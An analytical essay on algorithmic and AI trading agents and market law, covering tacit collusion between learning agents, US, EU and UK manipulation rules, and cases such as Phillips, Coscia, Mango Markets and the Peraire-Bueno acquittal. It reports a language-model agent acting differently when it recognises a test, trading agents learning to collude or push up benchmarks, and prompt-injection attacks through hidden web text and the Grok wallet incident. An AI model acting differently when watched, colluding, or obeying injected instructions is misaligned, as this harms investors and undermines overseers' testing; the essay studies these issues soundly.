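Goldstein's argument is weakest for language-model agents, which can detect signs that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ignored Wang and Saxena's false news items when the items were labelled as adversarial but often acted on the same items without the label. An agent that behaves well in an obvious simulation may therefore behave differently with a real account.

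Language-model agents may also coordinate differently from Q-learning agents. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which AI investors decided whether to withdraw money from a fund. Q-learning agents tended to withdraw too early, especially when conditions were uncertain. Language-model agents understood the situation better but held differing beliefs, which made their collective behaviour harder to predict. In simulated markets, experimenters have changed the size of price bubbles by rewording language-model traders' instructions. Results from Q-learning may therefore not apply to the agents that retail brokers now admit.

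Related work supports the learning-bias result more than the punishment result. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, studied algorithms that set prices as market makers do. These algorithms also stopped exploring too soon and settled on uncompetitive prices. Koulouris and Campajola (2026) studied two deep-learning agents that each have to sell a large holding. In one version, each agent commits to its full selling schedule in advance. Neither can react to the other once the sale begins, so any collusion in that version cannot depend on punishment during the sale.

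There is no evidence from live financial markets, partly because researchers cannot see which traders use which algorithms. The nearest real-world case that Dou and colleagues cite is German petrol retailing, where a 2023 study linked pricing algorithms to prices above the competitive level. But petrol stations post their prices openly, while a trader has to infer a rival's orders from a price that many traders have moved.

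### No agreement to find

Fortune (2025) described the simulated agents as having formed de facto cartels. Legally, however, a cartel normally involves an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including in financial markets. Investigators look for messages, meetings or other evidence of a shared plan. A firm that watches its rivals and decides on its own to compete less has not broken this rule. EU and UK law also cover looser forms of coordination, but still allow a firm to adapt independently to what its rivals do.

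The requirement makes sense for people, who seldom sustain collusion without communicating. It also protects ordinary business, since every sensible trader considers how others will respond. But the simulated agents sent no messages, and their owners could truthfully say they had asked only for profit. Dou and colleagues conclude that current law leaves this kind of collusion largely unaddressed.

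Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the agents' behaviour collusion, since the word implies a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues say there was none. They define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and any of them could gain in the short term by breaking away at the others' expense. Brown's objection is strongest in the noisy market, where the agents' restraint was a mistake and neither would have punished the other for correcting it. In the quiet market, the agents did punish each other, and other investors lost money whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion.

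An agreement is easier to find if the firms share a supplier. Competition lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when rivals coordinate through a common business partner. If several firms adopted one company's trading agent because they knew it would avoid competing with copies of itself, their dealings with that company could be evidence of a shared plan. It would be much harder to accuse firms of conspiring if they had merely bought the same popular product.

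Dou and colleagues also point to work by the economist Joseph Harrington, who asked whether the law should apply to a scheme of reward and punishment that keeps prices uncompetitive, even without an agreement. A regulator could test for such a scheme by disturbing a trained agent and watching its response, as the experimenters did. The test would find one among the agents in the quiet market but not among those in the noisy market, although both groups earned profits above the competitive level.

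## What the law counts as manipulation and what intent it requires

Manipulation law can apply to one program trading alone because, unlike the main US cartel law, it does not require an agreement. Most US manipulation rules do require a guilty state of mind, called scienter. This ranges from recklessness (disregarding an obvious danger) to specific intent (acting to bring about the forbidden result). In the EU and the UK, the civil definition depends mainly on the trading's actual or likely effect on the market.

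### Shares and other securities

Section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that creates active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Active trading for that purpose can be enough even if the price does not change.

The purpose requirement in section 9(a)(2) limits what the section covers. Someone who buys a share to attract other buyers, and then sells to them, plainly meets it. Someone who buys to lift a benchmark profits from a contract tied to that benchmark and may not care whether anyone else buys, so the section fits this scheme badly, even though both schemes push up the price in the same way.

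Section 10(b) of the same Act is broader. It prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main rule, Rule 10b-5, bans schemes to defraud, misleading statements and other conduct that works as a fraud on someone buying or selling a security. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a violation requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Court left open whether recklessness could be enough, and federal appeals courts have since accepted that it can, mostly in cases about false statements.

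The SEC does not have to prove that the price moved, so an unsuccessful manipulator can still break Rule 10b-5. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, cited rulings from several appeals courts on proof of price movement in *United States v. Phillips* (2025).

### Futures and swaps

The Commodity Exchange Act, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces, governs US futures. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it has also covered much of the market in swaps, which are contracts whose payments depend on a price, a rate or an event.

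The Act's anti-spoofing provision prohibits "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A trader breaks it by entering such an order, whether or not the order fools anyone or moves the price. The CFTC must prove the intent to cancel, and under its 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough. A market maker that cancels because the price has changed has not spoofed if it was willing to trade when it entered the order.

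This definition is hard to apply to some learned strategies, including the one from Cartea and colleagues that could profit when another trader filled its misleading order. A neighbouring provision has a lower standard of intent. It prohibits trading on an exchange with intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, so a program that buys heavily in the last few minutes could violate it even if every order fills.

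After Dodd-Frank, the CFTC added two general rules in its *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011). Rule 180.1 closely follows Rule 10b-5. It prohibits intentionally or recklessly using a "manipulative device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with a swap, a future or a sale of a commodity. The Second Circuit lists three elements: deception, scienter, and materiality (the deception would matter to a reasonable investor). The rule does not require an effect on price.

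The CFTC considers conduct reckless when it departs so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing. If a firm tests a learning agent, sees that it pushes up a benchmark whenever the firm has a stake in it, and starts live trading anyway, the CFTC would have a reasonable argument that the firm was reckless. The argument would be much weaker if the agent had behaved well in every test.

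A criminal conviction under Rule 180.1 requires a wilful violation. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fisher, Hecker and colleagues, 2026), which Phillips's lawyers submitted to the Supreme Court.

Rule 180.2 is closer to the older law. As the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on price manipulation* (2021) sets out, it prohibits manipulating, or attempting to manipulate, the price of a swap, a commodity or a future. The CFTC applies a four-part test that courts developed before Dodd-Frank:

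1. The trader had the ability to influence the market price.
2. An artificial price existed.
3. The trader caused it.
4. The trader specifically intended to cause it.

An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Recklessness does not meet the fourth part of the test, which concerns intent, according to a commentary on vLex. Merely knowing that a large order will move the price does not meet it either. The trader need not have deceived anyone. The rule covers, for example, a trader who buys nearly all the available wheat and then charges an inflated price to people who have promised to deliver some.

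Attempted manipulation requires only specific intent and some act towards carrying it out, according to *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019), a presentation by FIA, a futures industry association. Arnold & Porter's *Tracking the Expansion of CFTC's Manipulation Rule* (2022) therefore doubts that Rule 180.1 changed much. The law firm argues that by dropping the requirement of an artificial price, the CFTC turned attempted manipulation into manipulation, and the attempt was already a serious violation. This argument is fair for traders who meant to distort a price, but less convincing for those who were only reckless, because recklessness was never enough for an attempt.

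### How the artificial-price element defeated the CFTC

*CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) shows how much the artificial-price element can matter. Don Wilson's trading firm, DRW, held a large position in an exchange-traded contract that worked like an interest-rate swap. Each day the exchange set a settlement price, which determined how much cash position holders paid or received. Traders' bids during a short afternoon window could affect that price. DRW believed the contract was worth more than its settlement price and repeatedly bid higher during the window. The settlement price rose, and so did the payments DRW received.

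The CFTC charged DRW and Wilson with manipulation and attempted manipulation under pre-Dodd-Frank law. DRW and Wilson won, even though Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, describes their efforts to move the price as admitted and successful.

The dispute was about what the contract was worth. When interest rates rose, DRW's side of the contract received daily payments that it could invest at the higher rate. When rates fell, DRW had to make payments, but could borrow the cash at the lower rate. An ordinary swap without daily payments lacked this advantage, so the contract was worth more than the swap rates the exchange otherwise relied on would suggest. Judge Richard Sullivan found that DRW had bid what it honestly thought the contract was worth. The CFTC had in effect called the price artificial because DRW had tried to influence it, which made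 the second part of the test, an artificial price, a repetition of the fourth, intent. *A Closer Look At CFTC's Loss In Market Manipulation Case* (Brooks and Pease, 2019) quotes Sullivan's criticism of the agency's "abject failure" to produce evidence of an artificial price.

For example, suppose a rarely traded contract is worth $102 but would settle at $100, and a trader who holds 1,000 of them bids $102. The settlement price rises to $102 and the trader gains $2,000. The trader intended to raise the price and profited from it, but the price isn't artificial because it matches what the contract is worth. If the same trader bids $105 only to raise the settlement price, the resulting price is artificial. To win the second case, the CFTC has to show what the contract was worth, which can be difficult when few people trade it.

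According to Brooks and Pease, the CFTC's chairman quickly pointed out that the decision applied the agency's older powers. Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC would not have needed to prove an artificial price, but it would still have had to show that DRW deceived someone, and DRW's bids were open for anyone to accept at prices DRW was willing to pay.

### Can purpose alone make a real trade manipulative?

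In 2017 Neil Phillips, who ran a hedge fund called Glen Point Capital, paid about $2 million for an option. It would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any moment before the option expired in early January. Early on 26 December, with American and European markets closed, the rate was about 12.58. Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars at whatever price buyers were bidding and to keep going until the rate fell below 12.50. The banker sold $725 million in less than an hour. Phillips stopped the sales when the rate reached 12.499, and within hours it was back up to 12.545.

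A jury convicted Phillips under Rule 180.1 even though his trades were real and he made no false statement to the market. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2025.

The argument against treating such trades as fraud is that they contain no lie. The buyer really buys and bears the risk, and every large trader knows that a big order moves the price. If such trades were fraud, the same purchase would be lawful or criminal depending on the trader's intent, which nobody else in the market can see. The opposing argument is that people treat a trade as evidence of what the trader thinks an asset is worth. If the trader wants only to move the price, that evidence is false, much as a spoofer's bid is.

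US courts have taken different positions:

- In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), the Second Circuit expressed misgivings about basing a conviction on purpose alone. It assumed for the sake of argument that this was possible, and overturned the conviction for lack of evidence.
- In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), the appeals court in Philadelphia required more than real trades with a bad motive. The trader must have put inaccurate information into the market or created a false impression of supply and demand.
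- In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the appeals court in Washington accepted the SEC's view that a trade can be manipulative solely because of the trader's purpose.
- In *Phillips*, the Second Circuit held that intent may be the only thing separating legitimate trading from manipulation.

The first and last of these come from the same court, whose position has moved considerably. *GFL* and *Phillips* both require a false impression, and differ only on whether a real purchase can create one because of the trader's motive alone.

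The trial judge in *Phillips* told the jury that a trade with mixed motives was manipulative if Phillips would not have made it at that time and in that amount but for an intent to deceive. If Phillips would have made the same trade in the same way for a legitimate reason, it was lawful even if Phillips also hoped to mislead someone. Phillips argued that deception had to be the only purpose, and that the rand purchases also replaced exposure the fund would lose once the option paid out. The appeals court rejected this stricter test. It also relied on separate instructions that required the jury to find an intent to defraud and a purpose to disobey the law.

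Phillips also pointed out that Morgan Stanley, which stood to lose from the option, was trading in the opposite direction at the same time. He argued that if he was deceiving the bank, the bank was equally deceiving him. The court answered that Morgan Stanley was not on trial and that Phillips had not suggested it was breaking the law wilfully. That was enough to decide the appeal, but it leaves open how a court should treat two traders who want the same price to move in opposite directions.

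*Phillips* also does not settle whether recklessness is enough when all the trades are real, because the jury had to find actual intent. Yeres, Houck and Stuart (2019), in *A Bridge Too Far*, argue that it is not enough. Because intent separates an honest open-market trade from a manipulative one, they say, the CFTC went beyond what Congress wanted by applying the recklessness standard to such trades. In the version published by Clifford Chance, they add that the agency borrowed this standard from securities cases about deception and overlooked appeals court decisions that treated open-market trading differently. Their argument is strong for human traders, who can hardly be reckless about their own reasons for buying, but a firm can be reckless about what its program has learned to do.

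The Supreme Court declined to hear Phillips's case in June 2026. This sets no precedent, although *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as full backing for the appeals court. Besides, Fisher and colleagues had asked about other matters, namely whether currency trades that the Act exempts can support a conviction and how far the Act reaches abroad.

The law firm WilmerHale considers cases based on trading alone especially hard to bring. According to its *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), prosecutors have often looked for another basis, such as an implied false statement or a duty of confidence between the parties.

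A learning agent easily meets half of the *Phillips* test, as the agent in the earlier benchmark example would not have bought but for the effect on the benchmark. The other half requires an intent to deceive, but the agent was only following a pattern that had raised its score. Joe Hall, a partner at Davis Polk, observes in the firm's notice of *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead. LexBlog makes the same point about Rules 180.1 and 180.2. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply when they use AI, but did not explain who holds the required state of mind when an autonomous program chooses the trades.

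### The EU definition

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, avoids much of this problem because two of its tests for manipulation do not refer to the trader's intent. The first covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. The second covers behaviour that secures the price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to do so.

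Since a likely effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the price moved. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time. That case involved the trading firm IMC Securities and was decided under the earlier law.

Some parts of Article 12 do depend on what a person knew. Someone who spreads false information or supplies false data for a benchmark commits manipulation if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. But the Article also covers "any other behaviour which manipulates the calculation of a benchmark", without mentioning knowledge. An annex lists warning signs for regulators to consider, including trading that moves the price near the time a reference price is calculated.

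Article 12 names algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. Placing, changing or cancelling orders through them is manipulation if it has one of the effects above and does any of the following:

- disrupts or delays the trading system
- makes genuine orders harder for others to identify
- creates a misleading signal, for example by starting or strengthening a trend

A bid for 5,000 shares that misleads other programs about demand could meet this definition even without proof of intent to cancel it.

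Effects alone do not separate manipulation from ordinary trading, though. A pension fund that buys many shares also raises the price and signals demand, but its signal is true because the fund wants the shares. A regulator may therefore consider purpose when deciding whether a signal is misleading. This narrows the difference from US law. The EU regulator can use purpose as evidence, but the definition does not make it a separate element of every case.

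A trader can escape liability under the two basic tests by showing both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed an accepted market practice. Only a national regulator can establish such a practice, after considering how it affects liquidity, transparency and the normal working of supply and demand. The usual example is a liquidity contract, under which a company pays a broker to keep buying and selling its shares so that other investors can trade more easily. Regulators in France, Italy, Spain and Portugal have accepted these contracts under set conditions. A firm whose program happened to produce a new strategy will rarely find an accepted practice that matches it, so it must argue that its trades misled nobody and left the price at a normal level.

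National law can also still require proof of fault before a regulator can impose a fine. In Germany, for example, the regulator must show that the offender acted intentionally or with gross carelessness. A program's trading may therefore count as manipulation without the firm being penalized.

A 2014 EU directive requires the countries it binds to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional, with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Its definition also leaves out likely effects, so the behaviour must actually give a misleading signal or secure an artificial price.

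Azzutti's dissertation *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024) still finds significant gaps in the EU rules for self-learning programs. It recommends a clearer definition of manipulation centred on harm, and stronger liability rules. Such a definition would be easier to apply to a program, but the pension fund's purchase shows that harm would also need to be defined carefully.

### The UK version

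The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and its version, UK MAR, has the same core definition and accepted-practice defence. UK courts were already used to judging market abuse by its effects. In 2010, under an earlier regime, the Court of Appeal ruled against the market maker Winterflood Securities, holding that the regulator did not have to prove an intention to manipulate.

Criminal liability is separate because the UK never joined the 2014 directive. Section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to create a false or misleading impression of the market in an investment, or of its price or value. The offender must have intended to create the impression and must also meet at least one of two further conditions. The first is that they intended the impression to induce someone to trade. The second is that they knew it was misleading, or were reckless about this,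 and either intended to produce a gain or a loss to someone else or were aware that one was likely. Section 91 contains a similar offence for certain benchmarks. The maximum sentence is ten years.

Recent changes have mostly affected which markets the rules cover. In 2025 the government created PISCES, a trial system for occasional trading in the shares of private companies, and left it outside UK MAR. Regulations made in 2026 will separately ban cryptoasset manipulation from October 2027. Neither changes the definition of manipulation for ordinary shares and futures.

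### One program under each rule

The table applies these rules to the learning agent that bought at a $50,000 loss to earn $100,000 on a position tied to a benchmark, assuming that each rule covers the product the agent trades. The middle column shows the result if nobody at the firm foresaw the scheme, and the last column shows the result if a manager noticed it and left the agent running.

| Rule | Nobody foresaw it | A manager let it continue |
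|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(2) | Unlikely to apply: nobody had the purpose of inducing others to trade | Still doubtful, as the aim was to move the benchmark |
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Unlikely to apply without an intent to deceive | Possible, if the court accepts that real trades can be manipulative because of their purpose |
| Anti-spoofing provision | Does not apply: the agent's orders were there to be filled | Does not apply, though the closing-period provision might |
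| Rule 180.1 | Applies only if failing to foresee the scheme was reckless | Stronger case, but courts may require intent for real trades |
| Rule 180.2 | The price may be artificial, but nobody specifically intended it | Possible if the manager wanted the distorted price; knowing about it is not enough |
| EU Article 12 | Probably manipulation, though national law may require fault for a fine | Probably manipulation, with fault easier to show |
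| EU criminal directive | Does not require a criminal charge, as there was no intent | Requires one if the manager acted intentionally and the case is serious |
| UK MAR | Probably manipulation | Probably manipulation |
| UK Financial Services Act 2012 | No offence without an intent to create the impression | Possible, if the manager intended a misleading impression |

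## Whether tricking a trading program is unlawful

Fraud normally requires that someone be deceived. A program that raises its price after every purchase forms no belief about the buyer and does what its owner programmed it to do. A trader who works out the rule and profits from it can therefore claim to have deceived nobody. Defendants in one Norwegian case and two American ones have made versions of this argument. All avoided a lasting conviction for fraud or manipulation, though one of the American cases is not over.

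### Larsen and Veiby

Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers, used a program to quote share prices in Oslo. Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how the program changed its quotes after small trades. With these trades, they could move the price of a rarely traded share, then trade with the program at the new price. Police accused them of inflating the share prices of three companies, and they faced up to six years in prison, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*.

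A court convicted Veiby and Larsen in 2010. According to *Norwegian traders convicted for outsmarting US stock broker algorithm*, Veiby received a suspended sentence of 120 days and a fine of about £18,000, and Larsen 90 days and about £11,500. The fines roughly matched their profits, so together they had made only about £29,500.

Veiby's lawyer accepted that Veiby knew how the program would respond, but denied that this made him responsible for what it did. According to Information Age, Larsen said he had not set out to trick the program, whose behaviour was "fairly obvious" after a few trades. Two expert witnesses described the trading as common market practice, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

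In 2012 Norway's Supreme Court acquitted the two day traders by three votes to two. It found that they had acted with full transparency, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. Their trades were real, and Timber Hill could have changed its trading program.

Other investors did not choose the program's pricing rule and could not repair it. If ten single-share purchases raise the program's quotes by ten cents, as in the earlier example, an investor who then buys 500 shares from it pays $50 extra. Norwegian law at the time already had versions of the EU's two basic tests, misleading signals and artificial prices. The narrow vote suggests the case was close.

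### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

The Ethereum blockchain adds transactions to its public ledger in blocks, normally one every 12 seconds. Traders can see many transactions before they go into a block, and programs called sandwich bots profit from this. When a bot sees a large purchase coming, it buys first and sells after that purchase pushes up the price. In this invented example, the price starts at $1.00 and moves one cent for every 1,000 tokens bought or sold, and each trade takes place halfway between the prices before and after it.

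| Step | Price afterwards | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bot buys 5,000 tokens | $1.05 | Bot pays $5,125 |
| Ordinary trader buys 10,000 | $1.15 | Trader pays $11,000 |
| Bot sells its 5,000 | $1.10 | Bot receives $5,625 |

The bot makes $500, and the ordinary trader pays $500 more than the tokens would have cost without the bot. But the bot makes this profit only if all three trades happen in that order. If the large purchase doesn't happen and somebody instead sells enough tokens to cut the price to ten cents, the tokens that cost the bot $5,125 are worth at most $500.

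Prosecutors accused Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, of setting such a trap in April 2023. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes the method. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, and bots arranged their own trades around them. A relay, which passes finished blocks to the validators who add them to the ledger, was supposed to hide the block's contents until a validator signed a summary of it. The brothers' validator signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the contents without checking those fields, and the brothers substituted their own transactions.

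They allegedly took about $25 million in 12 seconds. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Yakira, a bot operator, testified about going to bed with $14 million and waking up with nothing.

The defence called this a legitimate trading strategy. Steptoe's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) stressed that the alleged victims had programmed their bots to make sandwich trades. DL News reported that James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, later argued that the bait transactions included no promise about the order of trades. Prosecutors also relied on an "honest validator" theory, roughly that a validator implicitly promises to follow the network's rules. Coin Center (2025), a crypto policy group, filed a brief against that theory.

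Jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "unlawful" and "misleading", according to ForkLog. After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, they could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* points out that nobody disputed what the brothers had done, but the jury had difficulty deciding whether to call it fraud.

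On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers on every charge. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood capable of influencing whoever receives it. Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read them. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions, and noted that they had not traded on a regulated market whose rules prohibited such conduct. She did not decide whether the conduct was moral, or whether it broke a law the brothers were not charged under.

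The acquittal ends the prosecution. Under *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked.

Clarke's reasoning has the odd result that software that checks less is harder to defraud in the legal sense, even though it is easier to steal from. If the relay had checked the two fields and accepted a convincing forgery, the falsehood would have influenced it, and the prosecution would have had a stronger case.

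### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg targeted Mango Markets, a crypto platform where programs handled trading and lending. A simplified example with invented numbers shows his method. A token trades at four cents. A trader puts $2 million into each of two accounts on the platform, and one account sells the other a contract on 100 million tokens. The trader then spends $4 million buying the token on other exchanges, which raises its price to 54 cents.

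The account that bought the contract now shows a gain of $50 million, and the other account shows an equal loss. The platform's program accepts the gain as collateral and lends the trader $25 million of other customers' money. The price then collapses. The trader abandons both accounts and sells the tokens for $1 million. After losing $4 million in deposits and $3 million on the tokens, the trader is $18 million ahead. The platform's other customers have lost most of the $25 million.

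Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets. A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud because the evidence did not show false representations to Mango Markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Mango Markets had no terms forbidding what Eisenberg did. The judge threw out the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so they could still consider a new trial.

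Judge Subramanian did not accept that Eisenberg's trading was lawful simply because Mango's code allowed it. WilmerHale explains that a platform's code can help define what its own users should expect, but has no bearing on prices elsewhere. Subramanian assessed Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market.

Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud acquittal, arguing that it "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They can appeal because the jury had reached a guilty verdict, which an appeals court could restore without another trial.

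Neither American acquittal gives general protection to people who exploit crypto software. A Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a consultant of fraud and money laundering in the theft of more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

### Fair competition and false signals

Traders have always tried to predict one another. If a human dealer raises prices whenever a certain customer calls, rivals may notice and profit from it. Techdirt's *Traders Convicted For Figuring Out Auto Trading Algorithm* made this point about the Norwegian convictions, since trading programs are themselves built to find patterns in other people's trades. It would be strange to punish people for exploiting a program's habits when programs are allowed to exploit theirs. The owner also chooses the program, keeps its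 profits and is best placed to fix it. If the law covered the losses of badly designed programs, their owners would have less reason to improve them.

One argument for treating such tricks as unlawful is that a program trades for somebody, who can lose money when it is deceived. If a supplier sends a false invoice and the customer's accounting software pays it, the customer has lost money to a lie even though no employee read the invoice. Danielle Kudla, one of the prosecutors in the Peraire-Bueno case, told the jury that "you cannot lie and deceive people for personal gain", whether by phone, online or on Ethereum. False signals can also harm people with no connection to the program who trade at the prices it helps to set.

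English courts doubted that a machine could be deceived, which made it awkward to prosecute people who lied only to automated systems. The Fraud Act 2006 removed the difficulty by providing that a person can make a false representation to a system or device, with or without human involvement. Clarke's reasoning is compatible with that approach. She asked what effect the false fields had on the relay's software, which would have been irrelevant if only humans could receive a misrepresentation.

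The fair-competition argument therefore works well for a trader who predicts what a program will do and accepts its offer, but it doesn't explain why a false statement should become harmless because software reads it first. The difficult cases are those in which a trader makes no false statement but creates the conditions that cause the program to make a mistake.

### Three hard examples

Suppose a market-making program relies on a frozen data feed and offers shares at $50.00 that trade elsewhere for $51.00. A rival trader buys 1,000 and makes $1,000. The trader has sent the program no misleading signal, and the purchase gives the program's owner a reason to correct the price. An exchange may cancel trades at plainly wrong prices, but it does so to deal with errors, and the cancellation doesn't imply that the buyer manipulated the market.

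The answer is less clear if the trader causes the bad price. A trader might buy one share ten times to make a program raise its quotes. The purchases are real, but their only purpose is to move the price. The Norwegian court acquitted on broadly similar facts. A US prosecutor could point to *Phillips*, in which the Second Circuit accepted that a real trade can be manipulative because of the trader's purpose. The prosecutor would still have to prove an intent to deceive, and the defence could argue that a sensible market maker would learn almost nothing from a one-share purchase.

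False orders are easier to judge because the US ban on spoofing depends on the intent to cancel, regardless of whether the bid fooled a person or a program. A spoofer can say that the bid is real while it lasts, since anyone may sell to it, but that doesn't disprove the intent to cancel. US courts upheld the conviction of the futures trader Michael Coscia, whose orders misled other firms' trading programs. Spoofing one badly designed program also takes business from honest traders.

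The third example is false news aimed only at agents. A shareholder publishes a web page with an invented takeover offer for the company, in text that software can read but human visitors cannot see. Agents buy the shares, and the shareholder sells. Apart from the choice of audience, this is ordinary information-based manipulation. The EU's rule on spreading false information covers signals about a security's price and does not require a human to read them.

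Under US securities law, the publisher's one remaining argument is that the false statement was not material, because no reasonable investor would trust hidden text on an unknown website. This argument is weak for a believable takeover report, which would matter to almost any investor who received it, but stronger for a claim that a person would dismiss at once and some agents would accept. Courts would then have to decide whether an investor who lets software do the reading can count as reasonable. If they decided not, manipulators could lawfully target people whose agents are easily fooled, and other people would trade at the distorted prices.

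### When the victim weighs evidence

A language-model agent's response to a report depends on who published it and how it compares with other information, rather than on a short pricing rule that a rival could discover. Misleading the agent therefore looks more like misleading a person. The false arrest report in Wang and Saxena's experiment failed without a named source. The deception depended on making a lie credible, which is very different from noticing how a program responds to small purchases.

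This weakens the claim that the operator should have repaired the program. Timber Hill could correct a pricing rule, but an agent's operator cannot list every false story the agent might accept. The operator can still limit what the agent reads and how much it trades on one report. Failing to do so may be careless, but US criminal fraud law does not generally excuse a liar because the victim was careless. The Supreme Court said in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that prosecutors do not have to show that the victim was justified in relying on the lie, but must show that the lie was material.

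Proving that a false report influenced a trade may be easier when the victim is an agent. An investigator with the agent's records can rerun the decision with and without the report, which is impossible with a human trader. If the agent buys in 95 of 100 runs with the report and in 5 of 100 without it, the report plainly influenced the decision. The test requires the same model, instructions and market data, but the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of a trial.

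The operator has handed a language model a decision that used to require human judgment, and false evidence has changed that decision at the operator's expense. A court can apply wire fraud law by asking whether the falsehood could influence the decision, as Clarke did with a much simpler program. It need not decide whether the model has beliefs in the way a person does.

Fraud law is harder to apply to injected instructions. A command such as "buy these shares" is neither true nor false, although it may be deceptive if the sender disguises it as coming from the operator. The user in the Grok wallet incident reportedly obtained the payment by asking for a translation. If the user made no false statement, a prosecutor would face much the same problem as in the Peraire-Bueno case. Computer misuse law might fit better, because liability depends on whether the user had permission to make the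 system act as it did, and a person can lack permission without lying.

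## Proving intent when a program made the decision

Courts cannot observe a trader's intent directly, so they infer it from what the trader did and said. A program with written rules provides further evidence, because someone had to decide in advance how it would handle each order. Such evidence helped convict Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose orders misled other firms' programs. Much of this evidence is missing when a program learns its strategy through training.

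### Coscia's decoy

In 2011 Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to build two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks. Ripple (2017), writing for the appeals court in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, described one round of trading in copper futures. The program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market (the smallest price step was 5). It then entered large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand look strong, and sold the five contracts. Next it did the reverse. It bid for five contracts at 32750, entered sell orders for 184 contracts at falling prices, bought its five and cancelled the rest.

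The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained one price step on five contracts. The programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times, entered more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, so the average round earned less than $100.

The most revealing evidence was the program's conditions for cancelling a large order. It cancelled the order after a short time, usually milliseconds, once the small order on the other side had filled completely, or as soon as anyone filled part of the large order. A trader who wants 50 contracts might have a reason to cancel the rest after buying the first few, but Coscia's small orders had no such condition. When the CFTC asked Coscia why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." Park testified that Coscia had wanted something that acted "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market.

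The trading records matched the design:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of Coscia's small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of Coscia's small orders |
| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-speed traders' large orders |

A high cancellation rate alone would have proved little, since high-frequency traders, as Coscia pointed out, cancel 98% of their orders. But in Chicago, his small orders were about 445 times as likely to fill as his large ones. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly the same size and cancel them all at the same rate.

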